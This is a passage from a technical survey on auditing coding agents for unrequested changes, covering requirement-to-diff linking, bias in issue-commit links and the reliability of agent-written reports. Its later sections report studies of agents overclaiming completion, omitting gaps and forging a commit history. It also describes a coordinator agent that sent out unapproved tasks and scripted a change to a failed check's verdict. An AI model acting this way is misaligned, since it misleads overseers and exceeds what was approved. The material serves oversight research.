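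Researchers usually prefer link recall to link precision because an analyst can reject a wrong link more easily than find a missing one. That makes sense for someone who wants to find all the code related to a requirement, for example before changing it, and who will check each reported link. But a reviewer searching for overreach looks mainly at changes without links, so a false link hides an unrequested change. Favoring recall works in an audit only if a person also confirms the reported links, which takes time. Otherwise, the cautious prompt is better, even though it raises more false alarms.

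### Linking requirements to a diff

Some recent work looks for links in a diff instead of a whole project. *SWE-Chain* (2026), a benchmark in which agents successively upgrade software packages, comes closest to a backward trace. A language model receives a release note, divided into numbered tasks, and the diff between two versions. The model must assign every hunk to one or more tasks, to "doc" if the hunk changes only documentation, comments or types and has no runtime effect, or to "others" if it matches no task.

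If the prompt used requirements instead of tasks, "others" would be a list of suspected overreach. For the CSV export, it should contain the renamed PDF variable and the delimiter setting. But the prompt's test is which tasks each hunk "supports", so a model could reasonably link the delimiter setting to the export. An auditor who adapts the prompt should instead have the model name any requirement that calls for the hunk or would fail without it.

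*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) links reviewers' suggestions to later changes in two steps. A code review comment usually quotes the lines it concerns, so the paper's tool, DesignHunter, first compares the first and final versions of the patch and looks for hunks that delete or replace those lines. A language model then judges whether these hunks carry out the suggestion. If no hunk overlaps with the quoted lines, the tool records the suggestion as not adopted. Requiring overlap narrows the search considerably, but it would miss a suggestion that a developer followed by adding code elsewhere. The method also can't link an initial request to later changes, because the request has no lines to quote.

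*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Classify Pull Request-Issue Alignments* (Altunhan, Kamalı and Tüzün, 2026) tests models on giving a single verdict for a whole patch. A pull request is "exact" if it does everything the issue asks and nothing else, "missing" if it leaves something out, "tangling" if it includes unrelated changes, and "missing and tangling" if it does both. "Missing" and "tangling" correspond closely to underreach and overreach. Human raters labeled 400 pull requests from Transformers, a Python library for language models, and judged 267 of them exact.

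The best model classified 66% of the 200 test cases correctly. By the paper's counts, 136 of those cases were exact, so always answering "exact" would have scored 68%. The model recognised only 36% of the 64 faulty pull requests as not exact and approved the other 41. These results are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best stage of training by its score on the test set.

The models were small or old, and a current one would probably do better. But the task is also hard for people. Two experienced raters reached only moderate agreement (kappa = 0.575), and a third settled their disputes.

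The open models in the study received at most 8,192 tokens (pieces of words), and the program cut off the rest. Because the diff came last, the model never received an unrequested change near the end of a long pull request. Altunhan and colleagues also found that the best open model's judgement about unrelated changes depended over four times as much on the diff as on the text of the issue. Relying mainly on the diff may be enough to notice that a patch contains two different kinds of work, but a tidy patch with a single purpose can still do something nobody requested.

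A verdict on the whole patch also leaves the reviewer to find the offending lines. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes an agent that would assign the same four categories and highlight the unrelated lines in the diff.

If the agent's session transcripts were kept, a reviewer can also recover links from history. Leith (2026) did this in *Between the Commits* for a 21,000-line program that Claude wrote over 25 sessions and 678 user instructions. His tool divides the code into blocks, follows each block back through the version history, and connects its changes to a user instruction, something the agent discovered, or the agent's correction of its own mistake. Unlike a comparison of wording, this can reveal that the agent added a block on its own initiative.

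However, one instruction can contain several requirements. In Leith's data, 46% of instructions had two or more parts. The request for the CSV export is a single message, so a link to it would cover the delimiter setting as well as the button. The reviewer would still have to divide the message into requirements and decide which one, if any, explains each block.

### Attributing code to words in the prompt

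A more ambitious idea is to record the links inside the model while it writes. North and colleagues tried this with gradients, which measure how much a small change in one token of the prompt would affect the model's output. They divided each prompt into requirements by hand. For every token in the prompt, they took its largest gradient with respect to any token of the generated code, and combined these values into one score for each requirement. The lowest score was supposed to identify the requirement the model had ignored, and they asked the model to rewrite the code with closer attention to it.

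In their example, CodeLlama had to write a function that generates a six-character string with at least one number and a repeated character. The first version didn't check for a number, and that requirement had the lowest score. The rewritten version met all three requirements.

The evidence from 164 short programming problems was weak. With the best way of combining gradients, rewriting raised the share of problems solved by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points across four models. Some rewrites also broke working code, because the method always treats some requirement as ignored. When the researchers asked for rewrites of failing solutions only, choosing a requirement at random worked at least as well as choosing the lowest-scoring one for three of the four models. Even when rewritten code passed, that was not direct evidence that the lowest-scoring requirement had been the unmet one.

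The method needs access to the model's internal calculations, and companies that offer models only through an online service don't provide it. Longer tasks create another problem because, as *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) explains, a word in the prompt can influence a later output indirectly, through text the model generated in between. A coding agent may write a plan, read several files and run tests before it edits anything, so much of the prompt's influence on the code could pass through those steps. *TokenScope* (2026), a newer tool for examining code generation, shows how strongly each generated token attends to the text before it, including the model's own earlier output.

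Even a perfect measure of influence would not show whether the user requested a change. The word "CSV" probably led the agent to add a delimiter setting, and an attribution tool would correctly connect the two, but the user never asked for the setting.

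## Missing and biased issue–commit links in software repositories

Many projects already contain trace links that don't have to be inferred, because developers often cite an issue's number in the commit message when they finish a piece of work. These are called issue–commit links. An auditor could estimate how often agents do unrequested work by comparing thousands of linked commits from public repositories with their issues, but many commits cite no issue, and those that do may not be typical of the rest.

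### How repositories record why code changed

Suppose the request for the CSV export is issue 41 in the project's tracker. The agent can mention the number in its commit message. If it opens a pull request on GitHub, it can write "fixes #41" in the description. GitHub then links the pull request to the issue and closes the issue when somebody merges the pull request.

An issue–commit link is much coarser than a mark in the traceability matrix. It shows that somebody asked for something, but the auditor still has to compare the issue with the diff.

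Some organisations require developers to cite the issue in the commit message. In *Traceability in the Wild*, Rath, Rendall and colleagues (2018) quote such guidelines from the Apache Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. But teams often run the issue tracker and the code repository as separate systems, as Bissyandé, Thung and colleagues point out, so the repository usually accepts a commit that cites no issue.

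To join the two systems, researchers search for issue numbers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *ReLink*, describe a widely used procedure by Bachmann and Bernstein:

1. Search the commit messages for patterns such as "issue 681" or "bug 239".
2. Discard numbers that mean something else, such as the revision number "r420" or part of a date.
3. Look for other formats that the project uses, add them to the patterns and search again.
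4. Keep a number only if the tracker has a bug with that number and somebody has marked it as fixed.

### How links go missing and how wrong ones arise

The simplest cause of a missing link is that the developer didn't write the issue number. In ZXing, a library for reading barcodes, a developer wrote in a commit message only that a name should be spelled "ZXingMIDlet" instead of "ZXingMidlet". Wu and colleagues manually linked the commit to a complaint that the program didn't work on a particular Nokia phone. The developer had replied to that complaint on the day of the commit, writing that the capitalisation was wrong. In large projects with many commits a day, developers have trouble citing every relevant issue, according to *Think Harder and Don't Overlook Your Options* (2026).

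A typing error can also break a link. Rath and colleagues found a commit to Groovy, a programming language, whose author had left an "O" out of "GROOVY-5082". The file, the date and the developer all matched the bug report, but a search for the correct ID would miss the commit. Developers also split a fix over several commits and cite the issue in only one.

Sometimes the tracker has no issue for a commit to cite. Wu and colleagues report that Apache developers discussed some bugs only on a mailing list. Someone may well have asked for the resulting change, but a search of the tracker won't find the request.

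Wrong links can come from numbers that only look like issue references, or from merges. One Apache commit copied an existing bug fix into a newer version and repeated the bug's number. Wu and colleagues count this link as false because the bug had already been fixed elsewhere. For auditing, though, the link is probably good enough, because the bug report explains why the code changed.

### Why linked fixes are a biased sample

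Missing links would do less harm if developers forgot them at random. The auditor would have fewer linked commits to study, but they would still be representative of all commits.

In *Fair and balanced?*, Bird, Bachmann and colleagues (2009) used historical data from several projects to test whether the bug fixes that researchers can link to issues are representative of all bug fixes, and found systematic bias. They also tested how this bias affects defect prediction, which uses past bugs to predict which parts of a program will have bugs next. According to Wu and colleagues, the bias affected BugCache, one of the prediction algorithms. A predictor learns from the files that developers changed in linked fixes, so if developers cite issues for only some kinds of bug, the predictor learns where those kinds occur.

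Measuring the bias properly requires knowing which unlinked commits fix bugs. For *The Missing Links* (2010), Bachmann, Bird and colleagues asked a core developer of the Apache web server to identify the bug fixes among all 493 commits from a six-week period. He used Linkster, a tool the researchers had built, to compare versions of the code, search the tracker and reconstruct missing links. The researchers concluded that the recorded links had serious problems. Wu and colleagues cite a count from the same research in which only 256 of 559 Apache bugs (46%) had a link. A core developer can recognise fixes that an outsider would miss, but this was one person's judgement of six weeks of commits in one project.

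In *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets*, Nguyen, Adams and Hassan (2010) found bias even in a commercial project that enforced strict guidelines for its issue data. They suggested that the bias comes from the way people develop software and not only from the search for issue numbers. Links may therefore still be unrepresentative when a team makes its agents cite an issue in every commit.

Wu and colleagues show how much the missing links can distort ordinary statistics. They compared the links found by the search rules with links that people had checked by hand in three projects (OpenIntents, like ZXing, is software for Android phones):

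| Statistic | ZXing | OpenIntents | Apache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files with a bug, checked links | 29.6% | 4.9% | 50.5% |
| Files with a bug, search rules | 14.8% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| Average days to fix a bug, checked links | 7.5 | 25.1 | 159.7 |
| Average days to fix a bug, search rules | 10.2 | 21.2 | 178.9 |

The rules always undercount files with bugs, because files affected by an unlinked bug appear bug-free. They overestimate the time to fix bugs in ZXing and Apache but underestimate it in OpenIntents, so an analyst can't correct for missing links by multiplying every result by the same factor.

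### ReLink and its successors

Wu and colleagues' tool, ReLink, recovers a missing link between a bug report and a commit when three conditions hold. Somebody must have commented on the report around the time of the commit, one of the commenters must have a name known to match the committer, and the report must be similar enough to the commit message. ReLink learns the time limit, the required similarity and the matching names from links that developers recorded explicitly.

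| Project | True links | Link recall: rules | Link recall: ReLink | Link precision: rules | Link precision: ReLink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZXing | 143 | 48% | 75% | 100% | 91% |
| OpenIntents | 129 | 67% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Apache | 1,035 | 76% | 87% | 75% | 75% |

The recovered links also improved defect prediction. Measured against the hand-checked bugs, a predictor's F1 score rose from 0.17 to 0.33 on ZXing and from 0.26 to 0.71 on OpenIntents. The larger gain, on OpenIntents, is based on only 56 files.

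ReLink misses fixes whose wording doesn't resemble the bug report, and those committed long before the bug is marked as fixed, as when an OpenIntents developer committed a fix in August 2009 and marked the bug as fixed a month later. It also learns what a link looks like from the recorded ones, so if the missing links differ from these, it will tend to find those that differ least. In a further test, Wu and colleagues deleted the bug numbers from a random half of the commit messages in two projects, and ReLink recovered some of the lost links. But Bird and colleagues had found that developers don't omit bug numbers at random, so this test doesn't reproduce the bias in real projects.

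Rath and colleagues studied the same problem in six open-source projects. They report that developers had linked an average of 60% of each project's commits, but about 48% of all commits across the six projects had no link. The unlinked share ranges from 4% in Pig to 76% in Maven, so neither figure is a good estimate for a particular project. The forward trace, from issue to commit, also has gaps, since about 42% of the bugs that developers had marked as resolved had no linked commit. An auditor who treated every issue without a linked commit as underreach would have wrongly reported these bugs as unfixed.

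Their classifier uses 18 clues, 16 of them about people, times and files, and two about similar wording. They tested it in three ways:

- For commits whose issue was known, it suggested three issues. The right one was among them 96% of the time.
- When it had to add links without a person's approval, they accepted only its most confident answers. At least 89% of these links were correct, but it found only about half of the known links.
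- For commits that had no recorded link, people judged its top suggestion without knowing whether the classifier had made it. Only 29 of 168 suggestions (17%) were correct.

The paper compares the 17% with a precision of 33% in the first test, which makes the drop look smaller than it is. A list of three suggestions with one right answer can't have a precision above 33%, so the classifier did almost as well as possible in that test. In the last test, it had to get a single suggestion right, and it usually failed because many of the commits belonged to no issue. Developers had reorganised code, corrected typos or added comments without opening an issue.

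Missing links matter more for an audit than for defect prediction. A commit may lack a link because the developer forgot to cite an issue, or because no issue exists. An auditor would expect to find overreach in the second group, though it also includes plenty of harmless maintenance and work that somebody requested in a chat. A tool that always proposes the most similar issue would give those commits a false justification.

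Like the tools that link requirements to code, later issue–commit tools use neural networks and language models. *LinkRank* (2026) describes PULink, which treats an issue–commit pair without a recorded link as unknown rather than unrelated. This suits data with so many missing links. The paper also describes LinkAnchor, which uses a language-model agent to search the repository for the right commit. Earlier methods judged each issue–commit pair separately, whereas LinkRank ranks the commits for an issue that may need several.

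A commit worded like an issue can still be the wrong match. *Back to the Basics* (2025) gives the example of an issue opened to upgrade the nb-javac component to version 11. The commit that shares the most words with the issue is the wrong one, because it prepares the component for JDK 12, a different version of the Java tools.

Other researchers try to prevent the gap. *Beyond Similarity-Based Generation* (2026) proposes generating commit messages that explain how the change solves the problem in the issue, so that the link is easier to recover. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* has an agent link each pull request to the best-matching issue. If nothing matches well enough, the agent writes a new issue. The pull request's author can edit or reject the link. I think writing new issues is a mistake for a backward trace, because every unrequested change would get an issue that appears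 to ask for it, unless the project marks issues that the agent created after the work.

### How often agents' pull requests cite an issue

*AIDev* (2026), a collection of pull requests by coding agents, is the largest source of data on agents' work in public repositories. The original release has detailed records for 33,596 of them, from GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. It lists 4,923 links between pull requests and issues, so at most about 15% of these pull requests have a recorded issue. The rest could still have answered a request made in a chat.

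The share of pull requests with a linked issue probably depends heavily on the agent. GitHub Copilot's coding agent normally starts when a maintainer assigns it an issue, as *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains, so the link comes from how people use it. *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (2025) collected 3,180 Copilot pull requests from AIDev that each had an associated issue. If these are all in AIDev's detailed records, at least 64% of Copilot's 4,970 pull requests have an issue, compared with at most 6% for the other four agents together.

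None of these studies compares the size, type or acceptance of agents' linked and unlinked pull requests, and a simple comparison would be misleading. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that maintainers merged 82.6% of OpenAI Codex's pull requests but only 43.0% of Copilot's. Even if an issue link made no difference to acceptance, these rates and the estimates above imply that maintainers would have merged about 55% of linked pull requests and 74% of unlinked ones, because so many of the linked ones come from Copilot.

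*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of a link. It builds statistical models of which pull requests get merged, using 64 features of 33,596 pull requests by agents and 6,618 by humans. Three features describe issue links and their context. Together, they helped predict the outcome for agents but not for humans, and even for agents they accounted for only about 1% of the model's explanatory power. The paper doesn't report whether a link made a merge more or less likely.

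Features of the submitter mattered far more, at 76%. In 77.5% of merged pull requests by agents, the account that opened the request also merged it. A merge is therefore weak evidence that somebody else looked at an unlinked change and wanted it.

Acceptance also varies with a project's previous experience with agents. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,262 attempts by agents to make software faster. Acceptance ranged from 33% to 84% depending on how often the project had merged agents' other pull requests. Comparisons of linked and unlinked work should therefore use pull requests by the same agent in the same project, as Qi and colleagues do for other features. Even accepted work can contain changes nobody noticed. When Qi and colleagues reran 30 of the merged fixes, 14 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover.

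References between pull requests are loosely comparable to issue–commit links. *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (2026) found such references in 4.2% of cases, and the referenced pull requests had taken more effort to review. If issue links follow the same pattern, linked work will have received more scrutiny than unlinked work.

A link may also cover only part of an agent's pull request. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, classified samples of merged pull requests from the same projects and found that 39.9% of those written with Claude Code had several purposes, compared with 12.2% of those written without it. The most common combination was a new feature with tests, which most reviewers would welcome, so the difference doesn't show that agents overreach more. But a pull request with several purposes is more likely to include something that the cited issue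 doesn't explain. Reviewers can't always rely on the description to find it, because agents' descriptions can misstate the change, as Banerjee and colleagues warn.

### What the unlinked commits do to an estimate

Suppose an auditor wants to know what share of an agent's commits contain overreach. (The numbers are invented.) The agent made 1,000 commits, of which 600 cite an issue. The auditor checks all 600 against their issues and finds overreach in 30, or 5%. The other 400 cite nothing. The overall rate is

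overall rate = L × a + (1 − L) × b

where L is the share of commits with a link, a is the rate of overreach among them, and b is the rate among the unlinked commits. Here L is 0.6 and a is 0.05, but nobody knows b.

| Assumption about the 400 unlinked commits | Unlinked commits with overreach | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| None contain overreach | 0 | 3% |
| They resemble the linked commits | 20 | 5% |
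| One in five contains overreach | 80 | 11% |
| All of them contain overreach | 400 | 43% |

Without further evidence, the overall rate could be anywhere from 3% to 43%. An auditor who reports the 5% found in the linked commits is assuming that unlinked commits are no worse. If one in five unlinked commits contains overreach, the true rate is 11%, more than twice the reported figure. Treating each missing link as proof that nobody wanted the change gives 43%, almost four times the true rate.

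The gap between the lowest and highest possible rates equals the share of commits without a link. If only 15% of commits had a link, as in the estimate from AIDev, and the rate among linked commits were the same 5%, the rate among all commits could be anywhere from under 1% to 86%.

The calculation also assumes that the links are correct. If a commit cites the wrong issue, the auditor will find that the commit doesn't do what that issue asks and may count requested work as overreach. In Wu and colleagues' Apache data, a quarter of the links found by the search rules were false.

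### Checking a random sample

The most reliable remedy is for the auditor to draw a random sample of the 400 unlinked commits and search the chat history, the pull request and the tracker for a request that explains each one. Choosing the newest commits or the ones with the clearest messages would reintroduce the bias.

If the auditor checks 100 unlinked commits and finds overreach in 20, the best estimate for all unlinked commits is 20%. The overall estimate is then 11%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 15%. Even a sample of 25 with five cases of overreach would narrow the range from the original 3% to 43% to about 7% to 19%.

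For some commits, the auditor won't be able to tell whether anyone requested the change. These should be counted separately. If 18 of the 100 sampled commits contain overreach and another 10 are unclear, the rate of overreach is between 18% and 28% among unlinked commits and between about 10% and 14% overall, before accounting for sampling error.

In a blind test, Rath and colleagues mixed a link-recovery tool's suggestions with issues it had not suggested, so that the people judging the links couldn't simply approve everything. The same precaution would be useful for auditors who use such a tool.

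### Reweighting the linked commits

If checking more commits isn't possible, the auditor can give more weight to linked commits that resemble the unlinked ones. Suppose unlinked commits tend to be large, and large commits contain more overreach:

| Size | Linked commits | Overreach among them | Unlinked commits | Expected overreach among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 500 | 10 (2%) | 100 | 2 |
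| Large | 100 | 20 (20%) | 300 | 60 |

The auditor applies the overreach rate for each size to the unlinked commits and estimates that 62 of them have overreach. Adding the 30 linked ones gives 92 out of 1,000, or 9.2%. This is closer to the true 11% than the 5% from linked commits alone, but it is still too low.

Reweighting assumes that linked and unlinked commits of the same size contain overreach equally often. That is doubtful here, because an agent that does something nobody requested has no genuine issue to cite. Accounting for more characteristics, such as the agent, the project and the type of task, can make the linked and unlinked commits more comparable but can't remove this problem. Reweighting also fails for groups without any linked commits, such as the work of an agent that never cites an issue. It is most useful alongside a small random sample, which can show whether its estimate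 is roughly right.

### Reporting bounds

An auditor who can neither sample nor reweight should report the whole range of 3% to 43%, along with the number of linked and unlinked commits. A reasonable assumption can sometimes narrow the range. For example, if unlinked commits contain overreach at least as often as linked ones, the lowest possible rate rises from 3% to 5%, while the highest stays at 43%.

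Only evidence about the unlinked commits can lower the upper bound. If the auditor recovers the requests behind 200 of them and finds overreach in 20, the number of known cases rises to 50 and the number of commits still unlinked falls to 200. The overall rate of overreach must then lie between 5% and 25%, regardless of which 200 commits the auditor checked.

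## How far a trace written by the agent can be trusted

The agent that writes the code usually also writes the commit message, the pull request description and a closing report on the requirements it met. If the team records trace links during the work, the agent writes those too. A reviewer who relies on these documents is judging the agent's work by the agent's own account of it.

Suppose the agent closes the CSV export with a short report. It mentions the button, the date format, the row limit and the test, all correctly. The rest of the report doesn't match the diff:

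| In the agent's report | In the diff | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Users see a message if the report is too long (R4) | No change displays a message | An honest mistake: the agent planned the message and lost track of it |
| Nothing about a delimiter | A delimiter setting (H7) | An omission |
| The agent renamed the PDF variable because the CSV export uses it (H6) | The CSV export never uses it | A reason invented afterwards |

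The diff proves the mismatches in the first two columns, but the last column is guesswork. The diff would be the same whether the agent claimed the message by mistake or to make the work look finished.

The session log gives limited evidence of the agent's motive. If the agent searched for the message, found nothing and claimed it anyway, it had seen evidence against its claim. If its reason for the rename first appears after the edit, it may have invented the reason or had it all along without writing it down. A reviewer should therefore record the mismatch and leave the motive open.

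### What session records can establish

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measure false reports without judging intent. They gave 12 models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked them to explain how they had scoped the review. A program counted a file as opened if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appears in no other file. Even by this lenient rule, the agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). A language model then sorted the reports on those runs:

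| Report on an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed the gap | 152 | 19.6% |
| Left the gap out | 213 | 27.5% |
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |

Models mislead in different ways when their reviews are incomplete. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 59% of these cases and never silently omitted the gap. Grok-4.6 made the false claim in only 10% of its incomplete reviews, but silently omitted the gap in 66%. An auditor who checked only for false statements would have missed these omissions and thought Grok-4.6 fairly reliable.

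Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. But the researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday work.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) compares 435 reports from real sessions with the conversation and tool records that preceded them. In 162 reports (37.2%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they established. The sessions come from developers who chose to publish their logs, and some claims could not be checked, so the percentage describes only this sample.

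Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents withdrew after a developer challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. The agent had often done real work as well as making the false claim. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request hadn't changed. Another said it had added a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had added only the import.

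Invented reasons are harder to identify. In 7.4% of the claims, the agent presented a cause as established when the records didn't support it. Those explanations were unproven, but the agent may not have made them up to defend an edit. Even if an agent later admits to inventing a reason, that doesn't prove it did, because the admission doesn't show what the agent had concluded when it wrote the report.

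Forged evidence is easier to recognise. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports 53 incidents of forged evidence and, as a separate category, 86 of unsupported claims. In one forgery, an agent caused a crash and then made up a commit history that put the blame elsewhere. A reviewer can expose this by checking the real commit history instead of the agent's version.

*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, found nine final reports that the records did not support, and all nine claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial work or failure. The numbers are small, but a reviewer can probably accept an entry such as "R4 is not done" in the usual case and should spend the time checking the requirements marked as done.

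Checking only when something looks wrong is risky. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about failures of delegated work, including agents that misrepresent their actions. The failures users rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

### Comparing descriptions with changes in pull requests

Session logs are often private, but anyone can compare the description of a public pull request with its diff. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, did this for 23,247 pull requests by five agents. They define message–code inconsistency as the degree to which the title and description diverge from the code changes, and estimate it with a similarity score from 0 to 1:

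similarity = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. The file-type part checks whether, for example, a description that mentions tests comes with changed test files. The task-type part compares the wording with the kind of task, such as a bug fix. Pull requests that score below 0.61 count as highly inconsistent, and 406 (1.7%) scored that low.

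The true share is probably higher. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand, and the published accuracy figures imply that they found 42 clear mismatches. The score had flagged 23 of these, and the other 19 were among the 569 pull requests it had not flagged. If the score missed mismatches at the same rate across the whole dataset, between 4% and 5% of the descriptions would be clearly wrong. This estimate is rough because the researchers deliberately sampled across the range of scores. The count also leaves out descriptions that are only partly wrong.

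The report on the CSV export shows how the score can miss a mismatch. As a pull request description, it would be a reasonable length, mention a test that exists and describe a new feature. The false claim about the message would hardly affect any of the score's three parts.

Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 partly or clearly wrong descriptions by type of problem. Of these, 45.4% described changes the agent had not made, which would hide underreach from a reviewer who trusted the description. Significant changes were missing from 22.0%, which would hide overreach. Another 18.8% were placeholders or generic text.

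Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Much of this gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 highly inconsistent pull requests and had only eight of those accepted. For the other four agents combined, the acceptance rates calculated from the paper's counts are 62% for highly inconsistent pull requests and 82% for the rest, which narrows the gap from 52 percentage points to 20.

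An association remained after the researchers controlled for the agent, the task type and the size of the change, but it doesn't show that maintainers rejected the work because of the description. An agent that abandons a task leaves both a wrong description and nothing worth merging. The paper advises reviewers to look for empty diffs and for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it".

Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared agents with humans, using samples of 647 and 571 pull requests. A language model wrote a commit message for each diff, and the researchers measured how similar in meaning it was to the real one. Agents had a slightly higher median similarity, 0.72 against 0.68 for humans. The researchers also compared each pull request's description with its commit messages, and here humans scored higher, with 0.88 against 0.86 for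 agents. They conclude that agents describe single commits well but are worse at summarising a whole pull request.

These scores measure resemblance, and a false description can closely resemble a true one. The second comparison is also weak for an audit because the agent writes both texts. If the agent claims the missing message in both the commit and the description, the two agree perfectly. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that their measures may not capture factual correctness. They report that maintainers merged 76.8% of agents' pull requests and 82.8% of humans', but did not test whether better descriptions raise the chance of a merge.

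*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also finds that agents' descriptions are generally close in meaning to their diffs. This is good evidence that most descriptions are about the right change, but weaker evidence that each sentence is true, because similarity scores don't reliably identify mismatches. When Gong and colleagues used a similarity model of this kind to detect mismatches, it flagged 60% of all pull requests, and only about 8% of the flagged pull requests in the hand-labelled sample were clear mismatches.

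### An agent that checks its own scope

Abdo and Brom studied what happens when agents must compare their own changes with a declared scope. In their workflow for Claude Code, the user approves a task list that specifies which files each task may change. A coordinating agent gives each task to a separate agent, the executor, and instructs it to touch only those files.

The check works like this:

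1. Before a round of work, the coordinator records the path, size and modification time of every file in the folder that holds the finished work.
2. After each block of tasks, it makes a new inventory and compares it with the first.
3. Every file that is new, changed or missing must be on the list of a task that the executor has already carried out in that round.
4. If one isn't, the coordinator must record it, stop the round and leave the file as it is.

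The study covers nine features in seven projects from September and October 2026. Five of the nine produced books, a research dossier or a research paper instead of software. The logs contain 247 checks, and the coordinator flagged 11:

| Source of the undeclared change | Checks flagged | Rounds stopped by the check |
|---|---|---|
| A program that syncs files with cloud storage | 6 | 3 |
| The coordinator, acting on the authors' requests during the round | 3 | 0 |
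| A verification command that rebuilt some files | 1 | 0 |
| The executor, which ran a syntax check that left cache files behind | 1 | 1 |

Three of the four stops were responses to a sync program, and only one concerned something the executor had done. The rule also failed to stop several rounds it should have.

In the most serious case, the agents were revising a technical book, and the coordinator asked whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. It mistook an ambiguous answer for consent and added four tasks to the approved list. A reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved them. The coordinator edited the tasks and sent them out within two minutes, without asking the authors.

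When the authors saw the new figures, they objected and ordered the coordinator to undo the replacement. The reversal was also an undeclared change, so the next check failed and the coordinator logged a stop. Seconds later, it ran a script to change the verdict to "yes, continued". The failed verdict survived only because the script targeted the wrong row of the log. Four minutes later, the coordinator checked the next block in the same round, and the authors had written nothing in between.

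The 11 flagged checks are a minimum, because when Abdo and Brom read all 247 entries, they found further undeclared changes that the coordinator had recorded as clean. In one project, the coordinator had regenerated parts of a data pipeline and moved files outside any task. On at least three other occasions, it took a new starting inventory that already included such changes, so later comparisons could not show them. Abdo and Brom give examples but no total, because it is debatable whether a change they had authorised themselves should count.

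The design has gaps even when the coordinator follows it. It doesn't cover files outside the one folder. Once a task has declared a file, any later change to that file in the same round passes, whoever makes it.

Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users. Claude Code analysed the data, which were mostly logs that Claude Code had written, and no second person checked its coding. The executor left only one undeclared change in the folder, but it might have behaved as well without the file lists or the checks, because the study had no comparison without them.

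### A reviewer that does not see the agent's account

One remedy is to give the review to a model that hasn't read the worker's explanations. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed them under four conditions:

| What the reviewer could read | Errors found | F1 |
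|---|---|---|
| Only the work, in a new session | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| The work and the original request, in a new session | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| The whole conversation | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| The whole conversation and its own first review | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The new session clearly beat only the last condition, a second review in the old session. Its leads over the other two could be due to chance. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which reanalyses the data, likewise finds no significant difference between the first and third rows. It also cites an experiment in which a second round of review increased false alarms by 62%. The reviewer missed more than 70% of the errors under every condition.

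The experiment is also an imperfect guide to an audit. A reviewer who sees only the work can't tell whether anybody asked for the delimiter setting, so an auditor must also give the reviewer the user's request. That corresponds to the second row, which did no better than an ordinary review. But Song planted errors rather than unrequested changes, so a backward trace might give a different result.

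The study itself had a problem with records written by an agent. For one set of reviews, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that created the result files. Song could not confirm that they were a reviewer's real output and excluded them. After this exclusion, two advantages reported in the first version of the paper were no longer significant.

A reviewer's independence is easy to lose. Abdo and Brom wanted their reviewer to receive only the document's location and its stage in the workflow, but in 39 of 81 recorded prompts the coordinator had added other text, including claims that it had fixed earlier problems. An ordinary program, rather than the coordinator, could assemble the prompt from the user's messages and the diff. Even then, somebody other than the worker has to act on the findings. The reviewer was right about the four unapproved tasks, but the coordinator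 sent them out anyway.

A reviewer can also read the agent's report and treat each sentence as a claim to check. Yang and colleagues built a detector, FaithDetector, that gives GPT-6 Astra the report, the session records and a list of typical misstatements to look for. They compared it with the same model and a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, using 2,356 claims that they had labelled:

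| Method | Alarms that were correct | Unfaithful claims found |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.9% | 87.0% |
| One-line request | 78.8% | 59.7% |

This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for the new session, although the labels come from the same researchers and may share the detector's errors. The method finds false statements, so it would flag the claim about the message. It can't flag the delimiter setting if the report never mentions it, so a reviewer needs the diff to find that omission.

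### File comparison by a program

In Abdo and Brom's workflow, a model ran the comparison, judged the result and wrote the log. An ordinary program could do all three with no discretion over whether a change counts. Abdo and Brom suggest that the program compare hashes of the files' contents and save an inventory after every block. Their coordinator saved inventories only for whole rounds, so nobody can recompute the 247 verdicts.

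They have not tested this version, but their cases suggest what it would change. In one, the sync program had only set back the modification times of two scripts, which a comparison of contents would probably have ignored. The sync program's temporary files and the file it replaced with an older version would still have raised an alarm. A team would have to list such programs in advance or keep the work out of synced folders.

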